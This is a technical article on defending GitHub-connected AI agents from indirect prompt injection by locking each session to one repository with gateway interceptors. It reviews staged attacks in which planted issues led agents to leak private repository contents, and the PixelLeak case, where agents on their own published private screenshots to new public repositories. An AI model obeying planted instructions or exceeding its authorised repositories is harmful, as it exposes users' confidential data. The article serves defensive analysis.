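# Binding an AI agent to one repository: session access policies and interceptors for tool calls

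## How agents reach repositories, and where a check can stand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by running operations, reading the results and choosing what to run next. Many agents work on GitHub, a service where developers keep software projects in repositories, some public and some private. Such an agent usually has a credential that gives it access to many repositories. A stranger who plants text in a public repository can therefore sometimes get the agent to read a private one and publish what it finds.

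The one-repository rule defends against this kind of theft. It ties a session, roughly one stretch of an agent's work, to a single repository, called the bound repository, and blocks any operation in that session that touches another. Either someone declares the bound repository beforehand or the session's first operation sets it. A proxy between the agent and its tools can enforce the rule if all the agent's requests pass through it.

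### From a sentence to an API request

Suppose Alice owns a public repository named `webshop` and a private one named `payroll`, and she asks her agent to look at the open issues in `webshop`. Issues are bug reports and requests, and anyone on GitHub can normally file one in a public repository. The model has no direct connection to GitHub. It produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with arguments, and the software around the model has to deliver it.

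Many AI applications send tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools that servers offer. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application in which Alice types, such as Claude Desktop or VS Code. It connects to the model and keeps the full conversation. The host runs a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. A server may run on Alice's machine or on the internet.

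The client begins by asking the server for its list of tools, with the arguments that each one takes. The host puts this list in front of the model together with Alice's sentence, and the model picks `list_issues`. In the documentation of its own MCP server, GitHub (2026) makes the owner and the name of the repository required arguments of that tool. The client then sends a message in the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), shown here without the metadata about versions and capabilities that a real request carries:

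```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_issues",
    "arguments": {
      "owner": "alice",
      "repo": "webshop"
    }
  }
}
```

The server turns this message into a request to GitHub's API. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository contents* gives the address for reading a file as `/repos/{owner}/{repo}/contents/{path}`, and the server sends the credential in a header. GitHub checks the credential and answers. The server wraps the answer in a tool result, the client passes the result to the host, and the host adds it to the model's context. The model reads the issues and picks its next call, which could name `payroll` instead. A request for the issues there would differ from the message above only in its serial number and the string that names the repository.

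### Whose credential the agent uses

GitHub does not let anonymous programs access private repositories, so the server uses Alice's credential. If she runs the server on her own machine, she gives it a personal access token, a secret string that identifies her to GitHub. If she uses the server that GitHub hosts, she can sign in once through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application to act for her. GitHub recommends this route in a practical guide to the server. Either way, GitHub treats the agent's requests as Alice's.

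Most of the server's repository tools need the `repo` permission, which GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines as full access to public and private repositories. Alice cannot limit this permission to particular repositories. She also cannot make it read-only, because OAuth apps cannot get read-only access to source code, according to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*.

Broad credentials are practical because one sign-in covers whatever Alice asks for next week, and GitHub's documentation presents work across any repository the user can access as a main use of its server. The same documentation advises users to grant only the necessary permissions and to keep separate tokens for separate projects. GitHub also issues scoped tokens, which it limits to named repositories and operations. When an agent uses a broad credential, however, the model supplies the name of a repository, and the server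 supplies a credential that works for nearly all of Alice's repositories.

### Planted instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. For Alice's agent, that content could be an issue in `webshop`. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on test repositories in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). A planted issue led an agent running Claude 4 Opus to copy private information into a public pull request, which is a proposed change to a project on GitHub.

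Even a capable model may follow a stranger's orders. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces this problem to how text reaches the model. The application joins Alice's request and the stranger's issue into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by their origin. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs commands that someone has typed into a form meant for data. Programmers fixed most of that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models offer no equally firm separation. Developers can tell a model to distrust what it reads, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can rephrase and try again, and the same model may refuse once and comply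 the next time.

Willison is a commentator and reports no experiment of his own here. His list of cases is better evidence than his explanation. It names more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, with reported attacks of this kind between 2023 and 2025. According to Willison, the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Most of the fixes were therefore changes to the software around the model.

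Willison's three conditions for the theft follow from the same cases: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send information out. An agent that meets all three is open to the attack, so Willison advises users to avoid the combination. That is hard to do on GitHub. Willison (2025) observed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server supplies all three, because it can read issues that strangers wrote, open the user's private repositories and create public pull requests. An agent in a session bound to `webshop` could still read the stranger's text and create public pull requests, but it could not reach `payroll` through that server.

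### The confused deputy

Computer security calls this pattern a confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its staff had given a compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form, permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

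Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had one permission from the company and another from whoever ran it, and it could not specify which to use for a given file. Alice's agent is in a similar position, except that all its authority comes from Alice and it confuses whose wishes it is carrying out. Whoever wrote the issue supplies the name `payroll`, Alice's token supplies the right to open it, and GitHub allows the request because Alice may read her own repository.

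This is privilege escalation in the sense that an outsider gains the use of permissions the agent already had. The credential itself gains no new rights, so an audit of Alice's token before and after the theft would find no difference. Invariant Labs, which was selling a product for the layer it recommended, placed the flaw in the agent system's architecture and said GitHub alone could not fix it with server patches. That goes a little far, since a server can at least narrow what it offers, as GitHub's does with a read-only mode that removes the tools for writing. But no patch to the server's code will make it possible to tell whether a well-formed request for `payroll` began with Alice or with a stranger.

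The standard remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Alice's request requires only read access to the issues of `webshop`. Hardy wanted to go further and replace names with capabilities, references that both identify a thing and grant the right to use it. He distrusted checks on names because a user may have good reason to name a file in someone else's directory, the list of sensitive files keeps growing, and the rules for opening a file at Tymshare eventually needed fourteen logical operators. A proxy that compares repository names is a check of this kind, but part of his objection doesn't apply to the one-repository rule, because it needs only the name of the permitted repository and nobody has to list the sensitive ones.

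### Five places for a check

Between the model and the repository there are five places where someone could put a check, and each has different information to work with.

| Place | Information available there | Information missing there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The whole conversation, including Alice's request and the planted text | A dependable mark of who wrote which part |
| Client approval prompt | The tool and arguments of the pending call, shown to a person who knows the task | Human attention, once the user has approved calls in advance |
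| Gateway | Every call and result that passes through it, for all the servers behind it | The conversation in the host, and any call that takes another route |
| Tool server | Calls to that one server, with the credential and GitHub's replies | The conversation, and traffic to other servers |
| Credential issuer | Every API request made with the token, whichever program sent it | What the agent read earlier, and why it is asking |

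A check inside the model has the most context but is the least dependable. Invariant Labs reported that Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model with extensive safety training, followed a fairly simple planted instruction, and that many off-the-shelf injection detectors missed the attack. Newer models may well resist more of these attempts, but any check inside the model still shares the weakness that the attacker is exploiting.

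Approval by the user would work well if users paid attention. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the client show the arguments before sending it. Alice, who asked about `webshop`, would then have a fair chance of noticing a request for `payroll`. But Invariant Labs found that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, and vendors are also moving toward fewer approvals. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, noted in 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code now defaulted on several plans to "auto mode", in which the user doesn't have to approve most actions individually.

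GitHub, at the far end of the route, can enforce a scoped token against every program that uses it, including one that bypasses MCP. This makes it the strongest place to enforce a fixed limit, but someone must choose the repositories when creating the token, and Invariant Labs complained that such permissions are often too rigid for agents whose work changes. The tool server can also inspect arguments, but since July 2026 the protocol gives it no built-in record of earlier calls. GitHub (2026) removed the session database from its own server when it adopted the new protocol version.

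The gateway sits between these positions. It is a proxy that passes tool calls and their results between the agent and its tool servers. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, a draft from the team that builds its agentic workflows, describes a gateway that offers a single address for several servers and runs without user interaction, so it does not depend on anyone's attention. The gateway checks calls with an interceptor, a program that it runs before or after a tool call and that can allow, change, block or log that call. For Alice's session, an interceptor would forward a call only if its `owner` and `repo` arguments match `alice` and `webshop`. GitHub ignores case in these names, so an interceptor with a case-sensitive comparison would also block a harmless call to `WebShop`.

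The July 2026 version of MCP makes part of this easier because it puts the method and the tool name in HTTP headers, where a gateway can act on them without reading the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For Alice's call, those headers would contain `tools/call` and `list_issues`, but not `webshop`. The repository appears in a header only if the server's developers have marked that argument for copying; otherwise the interceptor has to read the message body.

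The same version makes it harder for a gateway to tell which calls belong together, which it must do to remember the repository an agent is bound to. Earlier versions of the protocol had a session identifier that could be used to group calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists its removal first among the major changes. Without that identifier, a session is the span of agent activity over which the gateway keeps one policy state, and systems set its limits differently. GitHub's gateway keeps a session for six hours by default. Where the first call determines the bound repository, these limits also determine when an agent may switch to another.

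When a call fails the check, the gateway blocks it, returns a message to the agent and records the denial. If Alice's agent tries to access `payroll` in a session bound to `webshop`, GitHub never receives the request, even though her token would have allowed it.

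## Case reports: data that crossed from private to public repositories

Three security firms have published cases in which an AI agent put private material on public GitHub pages. Invariant Labs staged an attack using a planted issue in May 2025. Levi staged a similar one for Noma Security in July 2026, described in *GitLost*. Glow's *PixelLeak*, from September 2026, reports a case that involved real companies and no attacker.

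One successful run is enough to prove that data can move from a private repository to a public one, and both Invariant Labs and Noma published records of their runs that anyone can inspect. The demonstrations do not show how often outsiders use this path, because neither had a real victim or measured a success rate. Both firms also sell defences against the attack they describe, which gives them a reason to pick striking examples and call them critical.

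### Invariant Labs' demonstration

Invariant Labs used a test account, `ukend0464`, with a public repository called `pacman` and several private repositories that held personal projects and details about the owner. The researchers connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's MCP server. They filed an issue in `pacman` asking for more information about the project's author. Then, acting as the owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

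| Step | What the agent did | Repository in the call | Effect of a one-repository rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Went through the open issues until it reached the planted one | `pacman` | The gateway forwards the call and binds the session to `pacman` |
| 2 | Read data from private repositories | The private repositories | The gateway refuses the call |
| 3 | Wrote the data into a commit and opened a pull request | `pacman` | The gateway forwards the call, but the agent has no private files to publish |

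The pull request revealed the owner's salary, a plan to move to South America and the name of a private repository, Jupiter Star. Anyone can read a pull request in a public repository, so these details were exposed whether or not anyone accepted the proposed change.

The one-repository rule, which Invariant Labs proposed in the same report, would have protected the contents of the private repositories, but possibly not their names. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the planted issue also included a request for a list of the owner's other repositories. A call that lists or searches an account's repositories doesn't have to name any of them, so an interceptor that only compares repository names would have no name to check. The name Jupiter Star could then still have ended up in the pull request.

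### Approval fatigue

By default, Claude Desktop requires the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive owner of `pacman` could have stopped the theft either before the agent read a private repository or before it published text that included a salary.

Invariant Labs claimed that many users choose "Always Allow" instead of approving each call, but gave no figure. heise online called this somewhat reckless but conceded that it was probably not far-fetched, since people use agents to get rid of tedious work. Having to read every call would leave them with much of that work.

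Approval fatigue is the habit of agreeing to requests without reading them, which grows as harmless requests pile up. An agent working through a list of issues makes many calls, nearly all of them harmless. The call that opens a private file can use the same tool as the calls that open public ones, with only the repository name changed, so a user who has permanently approved the tool has approved both. A gateway checks the repository name the same way on every call, which is the main advantage of the one-repository rule over an approval prompt. The demonstration supports this argument only by example, since Invariant Labs did not test how users with different approval settings behave.

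### GitLost: an agent that nobody was watching

In Levi's case there was no approval prompt to ignore, because GitHub Agentic Workflows runs an AI agent without a person approving its actions first, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). Agentic Workflows adds the agent to GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automated jobs when something happens in a repository. A team writes the agent's instructions in a Markdown file, a compiler turns them into an Actions job, and the agent carries them out whenever the chosen event occurs.

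Levi's workflow started when someone assigned an issue, which on GitHub means naming a person to handle it. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It also had read access to other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. The planted issue was in a public repository, `poc`, and looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent fetched the README, the file that introduces a project, from both `poc` and the private repository `testlocal`, and published the two files in a comment under the issue. SiliconANGLE reports that the issue also targeted another public repository, which had no README.

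The stolen file contained only a title and a line identifying it as a developer's local test. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) confirms that Noma used its own repositories and attacked no real organisation. GitHub had safeguards against this kind of leak, and Levi got past them after repeated attempts. This one success shows that the safeguards can fail, but we can't tell how often because the number of failed attempts is unknown.

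The accounts disagree on two details. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the issue, whereas mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that the researchers did. A stranger who opens an issue normally cannot assign it, so Levi's claim that an attacker need only open an issue and wait depends on the organisation assigning incoming issues, by hand or automatically. Levi also reports that the attack worked with other triggers, some of which might not require the issue to be assigned.

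The sources also disagree about which model was used. Expert Insights attributes the run to GitHub Copilot, but the workflow's settings, which mcp.directory reproduces, are better evidence, and they specify Claude Opus 4.6.

They also show how little the agent needed to leak the file. The workflow requested only read permissions, and only for the repository it ran in. Access to `testlocal` came from a separate token, which critics of the disclosure called too broad. GitHub's MCP server ran in read-only mode, so the agent could not change files through it. To publish text, the agent proposed a comment to a second server, and a separate job posted it. The gateway's policy for that server accepted everything. mcp.directory concludes that nothing checked whether an approved comment contained text from another repository.

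### How the planted text reached the agent

The issue text could have reached the agent in two ways. The agent may have been instructed to look at the issue and fetched it with a tool call, in which case the text passed through the gateway as a tool result. Or the workflow may have copied the text from the event into the prompt, so the agent had it before making any call. GitHub supports the second method with variables that insert an issue's title and body into the Markdown instructions.

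GitHub describes a defence called integrity filtering, in which the gateway checks each item that a tool call returns and removes those below a chosen level of trust. An item's trust level depends partly on its author's relationship to the repository, so a stranger's issue could be removed. But the filter checks only what tool calls return, so it cannot remove text that the workflow has already placed in the prompt.

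The published accounts of GitLost do not establish which route the text took. Levi writes that the workflow read the title and body, which is consistent with both routes. mcp.directory calls the issue body the agent's task instructions, which suggests the text arrived through the prompt, but it reproduces only the settings at the top of the workflow file, and a variable that inserted the issue would appear in the instructions below them. GitLost is therefore not proof that integrity filtering failed, nor do the accounts show that a stricter filter would have stopped it.

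The route matters less for a one-repository rule, because either way the agent had to request the README of `testlocal` through GitHub's MCP server, and the gateway stood in front of that server. If the session had been bound to `poc`, the gateway would have refused the request, and the comment could have contained only public text.

GitHub's *gh aw mcpg* documents a gateway policy that lists the repositories an agent may read, and GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives an example that allows only one. Noma's run had such a policy, but its list of repositories came from a variable whose value mcp.directory does not show. Since the agent read `testlocal`, either the list allowed that repository or the check failed, and the first explanation is simpler.

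How the session gets its bound repository matters more here than in Invariant Labs' demonstration. There, the agent had to open the public issues before it could read the planted one, so its first call had to name `pacman`. If Noma's workflow put the issue text straight into the prompt, the stranger's text could have influenced even the first call. An agent that began with `testlocal` would have bound its session to the private repository. The gateway would then have refused to read `poc`, but the agent could still have posted the comment through the other server if the rule did not cover it. A workflow that runs in a known repository can avoid binding to the wrong one by declaring that repository before the agent starts.

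### GitHub's response to GitLost

Noma informed GitHub before publishing. It proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added one when The Next Web published *‘GitLost’* in July 2026. GitHub did not respond to questions from The Register, a technology news site. That month, mcp.directory found no change to the code and no CVE, the public catalogue number usually given to a recognised software vulnerability.

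A warning in the documentation would have been a modest but fitting remedy, because the gateway could already restrict an agent to one repository and Noma's researchers chose their token themselves. The case doesn't show how many organisations have made a similar choice. mcp.directory suspects that some teams have connected an organisation-wide token to an agent that answers public issues, but it gives no count.

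GitHub later opened Agentic Workflows to more users, making it generally available on 28 October 2026 for every repository on github.com, on both free and paid plans (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The release alone does not show that GitHub changed how the workflows handle requests to other repositories.

### PixelLeak: exposure without an attacker

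Glow found more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, posted from the accounts of developers at over 300 organisations (343, according to TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*). Every case Glow investigated began when a developer asked an agent to show that a visual change to some software had worked. Reviewers needed before-and-after pictures of the change.

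GitHub let people attach images to a pull request in a web browser, but agents usually work from the command line, where GitHub's program `gh` had no such function. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) describes an agent that tried storing pull request images in a private repository in the developer's personal account. Either the upload failed or the reviewers could not open the images. The agent then created a public repository and put them there.

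Glow reproduced this in its laboratory with Claude Code, running Opus 5, and a version of Minesweeper in a private repository called `internal_sweeper`. The developer asked for a new header colour and a way to check the result. According to the agent's recorded reasoning, GitHub fetches the images in a pull request without logging in, so images from a private repository would appear broken. The agent created a public repository, `sweeper-demo/pr-assets`, and uploaded two screenshots to it.

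The laboratory run is good evidence that an agent can expose private material without any planted instruction, but the evidence that this explains all 13,000 images is weaker. Mynavi News notes that Glow has not published how it found or counted them. In about a third of the organisations, developers ran gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow reports that agents found and used the tool at several large organisations, but a developer could also have run it by hand. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes Glow as an endpoint security firm. Such firms protect the laptops on which these agents run, so Glow also has a commercial interest.

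Even so, PixelLeak adds evidence of exposure at real companies, which the staged attacks could not provide. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of an internal billing screen that contained a utility company's records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. Glow has not said whether any outsider downloaded images from the affected organisations. Its count also cannot be converted to a rate, because nobody knows how many agents received similar requests and kept the images private.

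Companies had trouble noticing the leak because it happened outside the places they monitor. In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under a personal username, so a company that audited only its own GitHub organisation would have missed them.

### Whether the rule would have stopped the screenshots

In the staged attacks, the one-repository rule prevents a read. Here, an agent bound to `internal_sweeper` is allowed to read that repository, so the rule would have to prevent a write. The first call the gateway could refuse is the one that creates `pr-assets`. If the interceptor did not cover repository creation, the gateway could still refuse the upload, because it specifies a different repository from the bound one.

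All this assumes that the call passes through the gateway. Glow's agents worked from the command line, and at the manufacturer the session ran on the employee's laptop. A `gh` command run there normally goes straight to GitHub with the developer's credential, so a rule that covers only MCP tool calls would not have helped. GitHub Next says that Agentic Workflows applies its repository limits to `gh` as well as to the MCP server. A company could in principle build the same control for laptops, but it would have to block direct calls to GitHub.

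After a refusal, the agent might also have looked for another place to put the pictures. In the laboratory, it created the public repository because the private one did not serve the purpose. Glow advises companies to search gists too. GitHub hosts these snippets outside ordinary repositories, so a rule based on repository names may not cover them.

To prevent these leaks, Glow again recommends human approval. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that most agents have a setting that stops them from working unattended, and that Glow wants security teams to control it. A request to create a public repository is at least easier to notice than another request to read a file. But the advice depends on developers paying attention to prompts, which approval fatigue makes less likely, and developers who let agents handle the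 last chores of a task are unlikely to welcome more prompts.

GitHub removed much of the original obstacle on 1 September 2026, four weeks before Glow published. Version 2.99.0 of `gh` can attach files to pull requests, issues and comments, and GitHub says coding agents can use this feature. Attaching files requires write access to the repository and does not work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition companies run on their own machines.

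Agents may keep posting publicly even where the new function works, because updating `gh` does not change the procedures they have saved. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents had saved public posting as a skill, a written procedure that they followed on every development ticket, and had used it to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

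## A published demonstration: the interceptor that locks a session to one repository

In August 2025, three months after Invariant Labs published its attack, Docker published a defence against it that readers could run themselves. Docker makes software for running programs in containers, isolated packages that hold a program and the files it needs, and develops an open-source gateway for MCP. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) describes a script that the gateway runs before every tool call. The script ties the session to the first repository the agent names and blocks calls to any other repository.

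Docker supplied a Compose file, which starts several containers together. One container runs the gateway, with GitHub's MCP server as the only tool server behind it, and another runs a test client. The file gives the gateway an ordinary personal access token, so GitHub would serve any repository the token covers, and only the script limits the session to one.

### How the gateway runs an interceptor

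Whoever starts the gateway adds an interceptor through an option that sets when it runs, its type and its location. For the lock, the option is `before:exec:/scripts/cross-repo-blocker.sh`. The word `before` makes the script a before hook, which runs when a call has reached the gateway but not yet the tool server. An after hook runs once the server has responded.

Docker describes the exchange in a guide drafted for the gateway's documentation, and labels interceptors a beta feature there. The gateway passes the call to a before hook as JSON, the text format of the MCP message shown earlier. If the hook prints nothing, the gateway forwards the call to the server. If it prints a response, the gateway returns that response to the agent as the tool's result without contacting the server. An after hook receives the call and its result, and can either replace the result or print nothing to leave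 it unchanged.

The lock has to be a before hook. An after hook could keep the contents of `payroll` from the agent by replacing the result, but it would run too late to stop a call that changes something, such as one that creates a public repository.

Interceptors come in three forms. With `exec`, the gateway runs a shell script; with `docker`, it runs the check in a separate container; and with `http`, it sends the call to a web service. Docker recommends scripts for quick checks and simple blocking rules, containers for heavier analysis, and web services for company-wide policy engines and compliance logs. To keep a session locked to one repository, a script has to store the bound repository in a file because it starts afresh for each call, whereas a web service that runs continuously could keep it in memory. Docker used a script for the demonstration, although it says in its guide that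 relying on an external script would not make a good production configuration.

The gateway allows a call when the script prints nothing, so a broken script can let calls through. According to Docker's guide, the gateway ignores exit codes from after hooks, the numbers a program returns to report success or failure. If the same is true of before hooks, a lock script that crashes before printing anything leaves the session unprotected. A stray debugging line on the script's normal output stops the call, which is inconvenient but safer. Docker's logging examples avoid this by writing to the separate channel for errors.

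### The lock, call by call

Docker names the script and describes its logic but does not show its code. The pseudocode below follows that description and adds one step, converting names to lower case because GitHub ignores case in them.

```
target = lowercase(call.owner + "/" + call.repo)
bound  = contents of session_file      # empty before the first call

if bound is empty:
    write target to session_file
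    print nothing                      # the gateway forwards the call
else if target equals bound:
    print nothing                      # the gateway forwards the call
else:
    print error "This session is tied to " + bound

# the agent gets this as its result
```

A call that names no repository would need a further rule, and Docker does not describe one.

If Alice asks her agent to look at the issues in `webshop` and one of them contains planted instructions, the session might run as follows.

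| Call | Repository named | Stored before the call | Decision | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `list_issues` | `alice/webshop` | Nothing | Store `alice/webshop` and forward | The issues, including the planted one |
| 2. `get_file_contents` | `alice/webshop` | `alice/webshop` | Forward | The file |
| 3. `get_file_contents` | `alice/payroll` | `alice/webshop` | Refuse | "This session is tied to alice/webshop" |
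| 4. `get_file_contents` | `bob/webshop` | `alice/webshop` | Refuse | "This session is tied to alice/webshop" |
| 5. `create_pull_request` | `alice/webshop` | `alice/webshop` | Forward | GitHub's confirmation |

The third call attempts the theft, and it fails whatever the planted issue says because the script never reads the issue. It would also fail if Alice herself had asked for the file. Docker considers this a strength, since detecting malicious prompts is nearly impossible and the script does not attempt it.

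The fourth call shows why the script must compare owners as well as names. Anyone on GitHub, including Bob, can create a repository called `webshop`. Reading Bob's may be harmless, but a script that compared only the last part of the name would treat it as Alice's.

### What the script treats as a session

Docker describes the policy as one repository per conversation and, elsewhere, as one per session. The gateway has no access to the conversation, so in practice a session lasts as long as the script keeps using the same file. The Compose file puts this state on a volume, storage that outlives a single container, so that the lock persists between calls. In the same setup, the gateway listens on a network port in a mode that lets several clients connect.

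If the script uses one fixed file name, all those clients share one lock. If Alice's agent is working on `webshop` when a colleague's agent connects to the same gateway to work on `warehouse`, the interceptor would refuse every call from the colleague's agent. The lock would also outlast Alice's conversation, because Docker describes no step that clears the file, so a new chat the next morning could still be tied to `webshop`. A shared lock blocks too much, so it would not expose `payroll`, but users it kept blocking would have a good reason to turn it off.

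The script could avoid this by keeping a separate file for each client, but it would need a way to tell the clients apart. The sample message in Docker's guide has an empty `Session` field, so a script that received only that message could not identify the client that sent it.

A simpler solution is to start a separate gateway for each task, with its own empty state. Docker (2026) says in the README that the gateway can serve one client or several, depending on the connection mode. Docker's demonstration also includes a shorter command that starts the gateway without the Compose file and serves a single client by default. But if a developer runs this command on a laptop that also holds the session file, an agent with command-line access could delete the file and clear its own lock. The Compose file avoids this problem by running the test client in a container that cannot reach the volume.

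### Invariant Labs' rule

Alongside its attack, Invariant Labs published a version of the one-repository rule written in the policy language of its product Guardrails. This version searches the agent's trace rather than storing a bound repository. Invariant Labs' *Agents and Traces* describes a trace as a sequence of events such as messages, tool calls and tool outputs. An agent breaks the rule if its trace contains two calls to repository tools with different owners or different repository names.

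The rule connects the two calls with an arrow, which Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules* defines as matching any later event, however many steps come between. An agent therefore cannot get around the rule by making harmless calls between the two. The language also has an operator for events that directly follow each other, but it would miss most violations here because the first call's result normally comes between the calls.

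Docker's lock and Invariant Labs' rule usually make the same decisions. Docker's lock refuses a call to a repository tool if the repository's owner or name differs from that in the first such call. Invariant Labs' rule refuses the call if either differs from that in at least one earlier call in the trace. As long as refused calls do not stay in the trace, every earlier call there has the same owner and name as the first, so the two tests are equivalent.

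If refused calls do stay in the trace, the rules give different results. In Alice's session, the agent asks for `payroll` in call 3. Call 5 names `webshop`, but Invariant Labs' rule refuses it because the trace still contains a call that names a different repository. A single planted instruction could then block all further work on Alice's repository.

This should not normally happen in the setup described in Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Gateway*, where a gateway sits between the agent and its model. The gateway checks the context before sending it to the model and checks the model's response before passing it to the agent. If the response breaks a rule, the gateway returns an error instead. The agent never receives the forbidden call, so it has no reason to include it in the next request. However, the agent also loses the rest of the response, including any permitted calls.

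Working from the trace also avoids the shared lock, because each client sends its own history, but the rule then works only if that history is complete. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, applications drop or summarise old messages. If the first call to `webshop` is lost this way and the gateway has kept no record of its own, the agent can move on to `payroll` without breaking the rule.

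### Letting the first call choose

Both versions use first-use binding, in which the agent's first call determines which repository the session is bound to. Nobody has to configure anything, and Alice can ask about `webshop` in one session and `payroll` in the next.

This approach has the weakness that GitLost raised, because planted text may reach the model before its first repository call. This can also happen when an assistant uses several tools. Suppose Alice asks her agent to read a customer's email and then check the issues in `webshop`. Instructions planted in the email could make the agent open `payroll` first. Docker's lock would store `alice/payroll` and forward the call. Invariant Labs' rule would also allow the call, because the trace would contain only one repository. The agent could no longer publish a file from `payroll` in `webshop`, but it could email the file if the rule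 did not cover the email tool.

With declared binding, someone names the repository before the agent reads anything, so the gateway refuses `payroll` even on the first call. This limits the agent to the repository its user intended, whereas first-use binding limits it to whichever repository it accesses first.

An agent can also bind itself to the wrong repository without an attacker. If it writes `alice/web-shop` by mistake, a before hook stores the name before GitHub reports that no such repository exists. The lock then refuses the corrected call to `alice/webshop`. An after hook receives both the call and the result, so it could wait to record the name until GitHub had accepted the call. But if the agent sent two calls at once, both could go through before the hook had recorded anything.

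Declared binding avoids these problems, but someone must know the repository in advance. This suits automated workflows but adds a step for a person chatting with an assistant, much like choosing the repositories for a scoped token.

Docker's design would need little change to let the person who starts the gateway choose the repository. If that person writes `alice/webshop` into the session file beforehand, a script that works as Docker describes will treat it as the bound repository and refuse calls to any other repository, starting with the first call.

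### What Docker tested

Docker says the lock makes Invariant Labs' attack impossible and calls the policy bulletproof. The output it published as proof covers two calls to the same tool. The first reads a file in `testuser/public-repo`, and the script records that repository and permits the call. The second tries to read a file in `testuser/private-repo`, and the script returns an error that begins "SECURITY BLOCK".

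This is reasonable evidence that the comparison works. The script's decision does not depend on how a model interprets text, so repeating the same two calls would add little, and testing a wider range of calls would be more informative. In Docker's account of the attack, the agent calls `get_repositories`, which need not name a repository, before it opens any private files. The published output includes no such call.

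The output also shows no model, no planted issue and no attempt to publish anything. It includes an exit code after the first call, which suggests that a test program ran the script directly instead of sending calls through the gateway. If so, the test does not show that the script can read the messages the gateway sends.

The logging example in Docker's demonstration reads the call's arguments from `params`, while the sample message in its guide puts them under `Params`. The program that both examples use to read JSON, `jq`, is case-sensitive. A script that used the wrong spelling would get `null` for both the owner and the repository. It would lock the session to `null/null`, and every later call would produce the same name, so the gateway would forward all of them. Interceptors are a beta feature and the message format may have changed between versions, so the difference does not prove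 that Docker's script fails. A team could check by sending the two test calls through its own gateway.

Docker also has a commercial interest in the result. Ajeet Raina, a developer advocate at Docker, wrote the demonstration for a series that promotes the gateway. The series is billed as covering real incidents in which hackers broke into companies, but Invariant Labs staged this attack on a test account.

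Raina recommends OAuth as a second line of defence, arguing that OAuth tokens can be limited to specific repositories while personal access tokens often grant broad access. This is misleading for GitHub, which doesn't let users limit the `repo` permission to specific repositories. A token limited to specific repositories would still restrict the agent if the interceptor failed.

### Whether Docker still supports interceptors

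Interceptors first appeared in version 0.7.2 of the gateway in June 2025, according to pkg.go.dev's *interceptors* (2025), an entry in the public index of Go packages. Docker's reference page for the command that starts the gateway still lists the `--interceptor` option, with the same format as in the demonstration. But that page may be out of date, because it does not list `--profile`, which Docker's *MCP Gateway* tells users to set when they run the gateway themselves.

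Docker's other recent pages say little about interceptors. The README for version 0.41.0, from March 2026, omits them from its feature list, and the main documentation page does not mention them. Docker now also sells an enterprise gateway that checks every call against a central policy. Customers can write the rules in the gateway or connect a policy engine they already use. The product page does not mention interceptors either. *MCP access policies* describes Docker's newer policy language, which selects tool calls by properties such as the server's registered name and the tool's annotations.

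These pages contain no announcement that Docker has removed interceptors. They are probably still available in the open-source gateway, but a team that wants the lock should first confirm that its installed version accepts the option and runs the script.

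## Formal argument: what the rule guarantees, and on what assumptions

Docker's two test calls show that comparing repository names can work. But a planted instruction could produce any sequence of calls, which is more than tests can cover. A formal argument with an exact statement of the rule and explicit assumptions can cover every sequence.

### The rule and the proof

For a tool call c, let R(c) be the set of repositories that c reads or writes, and let r be the bound repository. The gateway allows c only if it knows R(c) and

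R(c) = {r}

The set must therefore contain r and nothing else. Suppose r is `alice/webshop`. A call that lists the issues in `webshop` touches only that repository, so the gateway forwards it. A call that copies a file from `payroll` into `webshop` touches both repositories, so the gateway refuses it. A search of Alice's whole account names no repository. If the gateway cannot work out which repositories the search covers, R(c) is unknown and the gateway refuses that call too.

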